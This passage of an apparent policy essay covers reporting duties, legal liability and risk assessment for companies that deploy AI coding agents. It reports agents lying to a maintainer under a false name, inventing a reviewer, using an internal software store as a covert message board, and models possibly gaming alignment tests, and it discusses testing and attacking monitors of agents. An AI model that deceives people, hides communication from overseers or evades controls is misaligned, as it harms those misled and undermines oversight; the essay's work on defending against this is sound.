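The company with the coding agent would probably have no duty to report under any of these provisions, because it didn't develop the model. Other laws might still apply. For example, if its agent broke into a European firm's customer database, the firm would usually have to notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours. But if the agent only lied to a maintainer under a false name, no AI reporting rule would require the company to tell anyone. The company should still tell the maintainer, who may be relying on the lie.

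IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the recent incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk and identified disclosure standards as an open question for policymakers. California's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage excludes many incidents that are more serious than an embarrassing lie but less serious than a catastrophe. A rule that also covered serious near misses would produce many more reports, but it would have covered more of the July cases.

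### Who is liable

An AI agent can't be sued, so a victim has to sue a person or a company. In the worked example, the victim might sue the company that ran the agent, the developer of the model or perhaps the supplier of the software connecting the two.

A company that deploys an agent is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

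Foreseeability is therefore likely to matter a great deal. Before July 2026, a company could plausibly say it had no reason to expect a coding agent to invent a reviewer, but that is harder to say now. Courts have not settled how much care an operator must take, or how to divide responsibility when the developer's training made an agent willing to deceive and the operator's permissions made the deception possible.

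Fraud and computer crime generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent lied and no person knew, it is unclear whose intention would count. Prosecutors could look for recklessness by the people in charge, where the law allows it. In the EU, new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. They mainly protect individuals who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data, so they would do little for a maintainer who only lost time arguing with an agent.

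Ezell and colleagues warn that companies unsure of their legal liability may avoid documenting incidents, which would leave investigators without records they need. Companies may have the same worry about a written risk assessment, since it could later show that they knew about a risk and accepted it. But a company that never considered a well-publicised risk is hardly better off, and the assessment might also show that the company took reasonable care.

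### Objections to assessing risk this way

The categories come from past incidents, so they may miss new kinds of incident. Anthropic has far more expertise than the company in the example, but it did not anticipate its own incidents when testing before release, because none of its tests used a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The categories also leave out some known harms, such as data theft without deception.

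Starting with access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company that restricts the agent's network and approves its outside messages will block many acts that nobody has thought of, because they would have to use the same few channels. The company should also ask what is the worst thing each of the agent's permissions would allow, whether or not it fits a category. For the coding agent, this would identify the risks of stolen credentials and deleted files. It might still miss harm that comes from combining permissions, or from a channel that nobody recognised as one, such as the internal software store that OpenAI did not expect its agents to use as a message board.

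A completed checklist can also make people feel safer than they are. Cotra (2026), one of the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing how to verify and audit AI companies' safety before there are settled methods for measuring the risk. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. If experts can't yet verify such claims, a company learns very little by ticking a box marked "aligned model".

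The table is more useful if the company treats each entry under "what would stop it" as a claim to test. It can submit a harmless draft containing an invented fact to see whether the approver notices, try to change a log from the agent's own account, and set off an alert on a Saturday night to time the response. Well-resourced companies need these tests too. METR reports that outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and, later, OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times.

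The company should repeat the assessment whenever the agent gets a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions, because any of these can change several answers at once. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a single test shortly before release misses many risks, since those risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It was moving into that role itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument still applies to the company in the example, because the same coding agent would be much more dangerous at a firm where nobody reads the drafts before approving them.

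Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. They are probably right about AI companies, which run very capable agents in large numbers and sometimes with the usual safeguards off. If a company with one coding agent can't find a safeguard that works for a permission, it can remove the permission and have an employee do the task, such as sending an email. AI companies often don't have that option.
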